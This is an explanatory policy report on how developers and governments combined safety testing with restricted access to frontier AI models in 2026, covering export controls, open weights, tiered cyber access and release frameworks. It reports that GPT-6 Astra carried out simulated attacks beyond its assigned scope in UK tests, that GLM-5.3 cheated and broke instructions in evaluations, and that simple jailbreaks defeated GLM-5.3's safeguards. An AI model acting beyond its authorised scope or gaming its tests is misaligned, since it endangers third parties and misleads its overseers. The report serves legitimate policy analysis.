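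The United States has already restricted a hosted service. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to make Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 available to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces the order to a report of a jailbreak in Fable 5 that might help people carry out cyberattacks. Two weeks later the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards. The legal basis remains uncertain, and a Harvard Law Review essay calls it an open question whether a provider exports anything when someone abroad sends a prompt and receives an answer.

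The order took effect quickly because every user depended on Anthropic's servers. It couldn't have cut off users of an open model as quickly, because they can run it on their own computers. The next day, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence, and Lawfare notes that Z.ai advertised it as a model that any company could run regardless of borders. Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 before the order, so the restriction didn't create this substitute, but it gave foreign customers a reason to choose it.

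China may start to control model weights before they are published. On 16 October, its government proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the draft would cover models trained on "important data" if they have at least 2 trillion weights or rank among the world's top ten. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and open-source exports could receive automatic licences. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the draft as a possible shift in Beijing's policy. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register covered exports immediately, while the government decides on the final rules. If licences for open models are automatic,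 little may change at first, but Beijing could still stop a particular release.

An American licensing system for model weights might face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, and thinks any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way.

Governments can also limit access to chips. According to CNAS, on 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese companies' remote access to computing power. Such rules can slow training of the next model and may make the largest existing models harder to run at scale, but they don't affect small models that already run on ordinary computers. According to an article in Just Security, export controls may gain time but can't determine who leads in AI once open releases have spread the technology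 around the world.

### Countries without a frontier developer

For most countries, the leading closed models are a foreign service that another government can interrupt. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next, it would hurt both the economies that build on American AI and the American companies that supply it.

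Few countries can respond by training a frontier model of their own. Gomes cites figures showing that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of them offer the chips used for AI. The United States has about three quarters of the world's AI computing cluster performance, and China about 15%. The cost of running a trained model has fallen very quickly, but Gomes points out that this doesn't give a country the means to train one.

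Open weights give these countries another option. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen two days after the American order. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* lists Danish, Bulgarian and Polish projects based wholly or partly on models from the French developer Mistral. A government that holds the weights can adapt the model to its own language, keep citizens' data in the country and keep using the model whatever happens abroad. If every capable developer closed its models, this option would disappear, and a few companies and the governments that regulate them would decide who could use advanced AI. This is a serious drawback of restriction, and safety testing doesn't remove it.

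Open weights reduce this dependence but do not end it. CFG, a European think tank, warns that Europe would only exchange one dependency for another if it adopted Chinese open models uncritically. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Chinese companies follow a commercial strategy of giving away the weights and selling the products and services around them. The supplier can also stop publishing new weights. Shivam (2026) explains in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that Indian companies face this uncertainty under China's draft rules.

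A country that has already downloaded a model would keep it, but the model would fall further behind the frontier. If it was four months behind when the releases stopped, it would be about 16 months behind a year later. That might not matter much for translating documents or answering tax questions, but it would matter more for defending a power grid against attackers with newer models.

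## How are evaluation and restricted access combined in practice?

Developers of the most capable models usually use both routes, because each depends on the other. They need test results to decide how much access to give. They also need to control access for those results to stay valid for the deployed model, because people who have the weights can run it without its filters or retrain it.

Limited access can also produce new evidence. Casper and colleagues describe staged deployment as a way for developers to watch for unexpected uses and change their plans before fully opening a model, though they list it among the field's open technical problems. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai and Thinking Machines each combined testing with some control over access. The shortest of these arrangements lasted about two weeks, and the longest was indefinite.

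### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine. Another was in a line of video software that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the fault. Mythos Preview found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance.

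Anthropic therefore gave the model first to people who could fix such flaws. Project Glasswing started with 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, plus more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They had to use the model for defensive work and share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. It said it would offer models of this class more widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs, and that it would first try those safeguards on a less capable model.

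In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, each of which had to meet its security requirements before getting access, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A week later, it released a Mythos-class model, Claude Fable 5, to the public with safeguards, according to South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). The American export order soon interrupted access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

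Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the current Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable's safeguards block or limit its work in risky areas, while vetted organisations can use Mythos with fewer restrictions. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, so the safeguards had little effect on performance on that test. Anthropic can offer the same weights under different terms only because it hosts both versions.

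On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with an older programme for security professionals. The table combines the conditions given in CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers and proven researchers, after an identity check |
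| Red Team | Also authorised simulated attacks | Organisations only, with business verification and stricter login security |
| Specialized | Also tests of systems such as power grids, flight control and interbank transfers | A small group that Anthropic vets together with the US government, including existing Glasswing members |

TechRadar reported in *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* that when Anthropic released the 5.2 models in November, Fable was open to all users, but Mythos still required an application. By default, Anthropic also keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days for safety monitoring. This is a drawback for an organisation investigating its own weaknesses, and Anthropic is preparing a version in which the monitored data stays in the customer's systems.

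Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's own scanning found about 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 of the total have so far been rated high or critical in severity. Punto Informatico adds that the figures come from only 33 organisations and that developers have released just over 9,300 patches. That is about one patch for every 14 flaws. One patch may fix several flaws, and many flaws are minor, but the programme has clearly found flaws much faster than the industry has fixed them.

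### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also released one model on different terms to different users. On 7 August, it said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI therefore restricted its own staff because of the assessment before any customer was affected. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, named Astra as OpenAI's first model at that level.

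Two days later, OpenAI began offering Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to add paying ChatGPT users and API customers within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a lasting arrangement in which organisations must register with OpenAI or Anthropic to use the models most capable of exploiting flaws. By late November, Anthropic's comparison table for its own models listed a separate "GPT-6 Cyber".

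The UK's AISI tested a version of Astra before release with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra, without being asked, completed a simulated software supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs.

Vetting customers does little about this kind of behaviour, because a model given an authorised task by an honest security team might still attack somebody else's system. The provider has to find the tendency by testing and then reduce it, or contain the model while it works. The next version had a similar problem. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed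 within its authorised scope.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai also restricted a model because of its cyber abilities, but only briefly. When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Meanwhile, selected security partners could use the model in controlled settings, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to the best of his knowledge, no Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying open weights before, as quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. (Concordia AI later wrote its risk framework with Z.ai.)

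The model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as Z.ai increased post-training. Z.ai intended some of this improvement, since Axios reports that it let the model practise cyber tasks. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, slightly ahead of the American models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, it scored 54.4, compared with 24.4 for GLM-5.2 and over 76 for both American models.

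GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights had been public since June. Z.ai more than doubled the ExploitBench score in two months by further training alone. A developer that relied on GLM-5.2's score would therefore have badly underestimated how capable a team with Z.ai's resources could make the model.

The partners included Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security companies such as Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that tests with these partners found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects. These results are good evidence of what the model can do, but they don't show how well its safeguards would work.

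Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, three days early, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. That left about seven working days for outside evaluation after the announcement, compared with the 20 that are appropriate for most such evaluations under the European Union's code of practice. Some partners had evidently started earlier, though. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified or used the model. The model card later showed about 410,000 downloads in a month.

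Several outside assessments came only after this. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model in an assessment published on 17 September. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, published their own tests on 29 September. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated cases but didn't work on Claude models with safeguards.

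Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this comparison. But CAISI had already found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed the model to help develop cyber exploits. It finished that assessment in July, before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues also accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders.

Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports a direct comparison between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview, the model that had led to Glasswing. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. A difference of six could easily be chance. On this test at least, Glasswing's head start had lasted less than five months.

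Two more assessments appeared at the end of October. The testing company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete multistage attacks but violated instructions in separate tests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than twice that of its predecessor (日本時事新聞, 2026, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*). These findings can help defenders decide what to prepare for, but they came about nine weeks too late to affect the release.

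### Inkling and a sequence of stages

Thinking Machines had an easier decision with Inkling and Inkling-Small, because neither was among the most capable models. Besides its fine-tuning study and the four outside tests, the company ran three sets of internal tests. One covered weapons-related knowledge and hacking, and whether the models could apply that knowledge. Another covered harmful requests more generally, including requests made while a model was using tools. The last mixed harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones in 17 languages, using text, images and audio. The results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

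Thinking Machines then released both models for anyone to run and customise, on the grounds that they added little to the risk from existing open models. It doesn't expect this reasoning to work for later models closer to the frontier, and for those it proposes to widen access in stages:

- Defenders get early access to prompt the model, so that they can find and repair weaknesses before attackers can use it. Thinking Machines gives Glasswing as an example.
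- Vetted defenders can fine-tune the model on the provider's servers to build protective tools. The team that won a US government contest for finding and fixing software flaws had fine-tuned a model for the purpose.
- Vetted safety researchers get white-box access, because some weaknesses, such as how shallow refusal training is, came to light only through work on the weights.
- The public gets monitored access, which lets the provider see how people try to misuse the model before it gives up control.

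The last step is to publish the weights, but a developer can stop at any earlier stage. Under the scheme, the developer chooses the most open option that the evidence supports. Hosted fine-tuning is important here because it offers many of the benefits of open weights while letting the provider revoke access. Thinking Machines also sells such a service, Tinker, so the scheme suits its business, though that doesn't make the reasoning wrong.

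Anthropic has used the first and last of these stages for its Mythos-class models and still keeps their weights closed. Z.ai gave selected partners access and released open weights less than two weeks later. Thinking Machines gave outside testers early access to Inkling but didn't say in its announcement that the models went through the full sequence.

### Green, yellow and red zones

In the framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026, Tse and colleagues sort releases by risk instead of by stage, placing each model in one of three zones.

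In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone strips the model's safeguards or fine-tunes it maliciously, and the developer may publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with extra measures, so the developer restricts the release, for example by staging it, giving access only to vetted researchers, or hosting the model while evaluating whether to publish the weights. A model enters the red zone when it crosses a "red line", an outcome the framework treats as unacceptable, such as certain kinds of help with biological weapons. The developer then suspends the release until it has reassessed the model.

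Developers judge the zone from four factors taken together. Three raise the risk: where people will use the model, who might cause harm with it, and what it can do. The fourth, society's resilience, offsets them. An open release makes the first two worse, because people can run the model in settings the developer never considered, and the developer can't choose which of the four types of attacker get access. It also changes the measure of capability to the most a well-resourced actor could get from the weights. Tse and colleagues therefore set the capability threshold lower for an open release. A hosted model can be more capable before it reaches the same zone, since filters, monitoring and bans reduce the risk.

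The framework has no numerical scale, so this example uses an invented one. Suppose developers score cyber ability from 0 to 100, with the yellow zone starting at 50 and the red zone at 60. The zones apply to the ability an attacker can use. A new model scores 40 as released because it refuses many of the tasks, but it scores 65 after a well-funded team removes the refusals and trains it further.

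| | Closed release | Open release |
|---|---|---|
| Score as released | 40 | 40 |
| Score the developer has to judge | 40, for the hosted system | 65, for the strongest modified version |
| Released score at which yellow begins | 50 | 25 |
| Released score at which red begins | 60 | 35 |
| Zone | Green | Red |

The thresholds for the open release are 25 points lower because tampering adds 25 points to this model. The developer could offer the model as a service but would have to withhold the weights. In practice Tse and colleagues would probably want a larger margin, since nobody can ban the users of a downloaded model and someone else might be able to exceed the team's 65.

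The closed release is in the green zone only while its safeguards work. If attackers could regularly get 55 points of help by spreading a project over many innocent-looking requests, the closed release would be in the yellow zone as well. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that setting higher thresholds for closed models assumes effective internal governance.

A model can also move between zones even if the developer doesn't change its weights. Suppose companies fix their most exposed software over the next six months, so that yellow begins at 70 and red at 80. The open release, at 65, becomes green. But if somebody finds a better way to train the model and raises its score to 75, the model is yellow. The developer has to keep testing both the model and society's defences. If the model turns red after the developer has published the weights, the developer can only help others respond.

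Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release and write that Z.ai published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations and preparations. However, they cite Z.ai's announcement of 14 August, which came before the weights were released. They also don't say which zone GLM-5.3 was in. If it was green, modified copies had to be acceptable too. If it was yellow, something should have changed before Z.ai lifted the restrictions, and they don't explain what.

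### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate some general-purpose models but lets them choose whether to publish the weights. The requirement applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must evaluate and adversarially test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

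These duties also cover open-weight models. The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. Providers can use the voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. *Beyond the Binary* explains that, because developers can't easily monitor open weights after release, the code encourages them to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model.

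Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules by demanding information, evaluating a model itself or through independent experts, and fining a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider can fully obey a recall order only if it has kept the weights closed, so the Commission's strongest power over open models depends on finding the problem before release.

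Illinois's audit law also takes the evaluation route, because an audit checks a developer but does not itself limit who may download a model. The American export order against Anthropic legally restricted access, but only to two models.

### What counts as enough evidence

None of these schemes specifies how much evidence a developer needs before it widens access. Thinking Machines says it hasn't decided what would justify moving to the next stage of its sequence, how much uncertainty to accept, which changes should make it pause, or how to measure whether defenders are ready. It promised a more detailed framework later. Tse and colleagues ask developers to judge their four factors holistically, so two careful developers could put the same model in different zones.

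Finding no misuse during an early stage of restricted access is limited evidence that wider release would be safe. Suppose a developer gives 200 vetted organisations access for three months and finds no misuse. By the rule of thumb for trials without a failure, fewer than about 1.5% of similar organisations would misuse the model over a similar period. But the vetting was meant to exclude the people most likely to misuse it, so the result provides very little information about the general public. It also covers only misuse that the developer could detect. A monitored public stage would be more informative, though it wouldn't reveal misuse by people who are waiting until they can get an unmonitored copy.

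Defenders' readiness is just as hard to measure. A developer could count patches, but nobody has said whether one patch for every 14 flaws is enough, or whether the developer should wait until half the serious flaws are fixed. A patch also protects only the users who install it. For biological risks, defenders may have nothing as easy to count as patches.

Waiting for a high standard of readiness might not work anyway, because another developer can end the preparation period by releasing a similar model. The Centre for Future Generations warned in *Beyond the Binary* that one company could freely publish a model that another considered too dangerous to release openly. Thirteen months later, while Anthropic was still vetting the organisations that could use Mythos Preview, Z.ai published a model that did about as well on Anthropic's test of building exploits.
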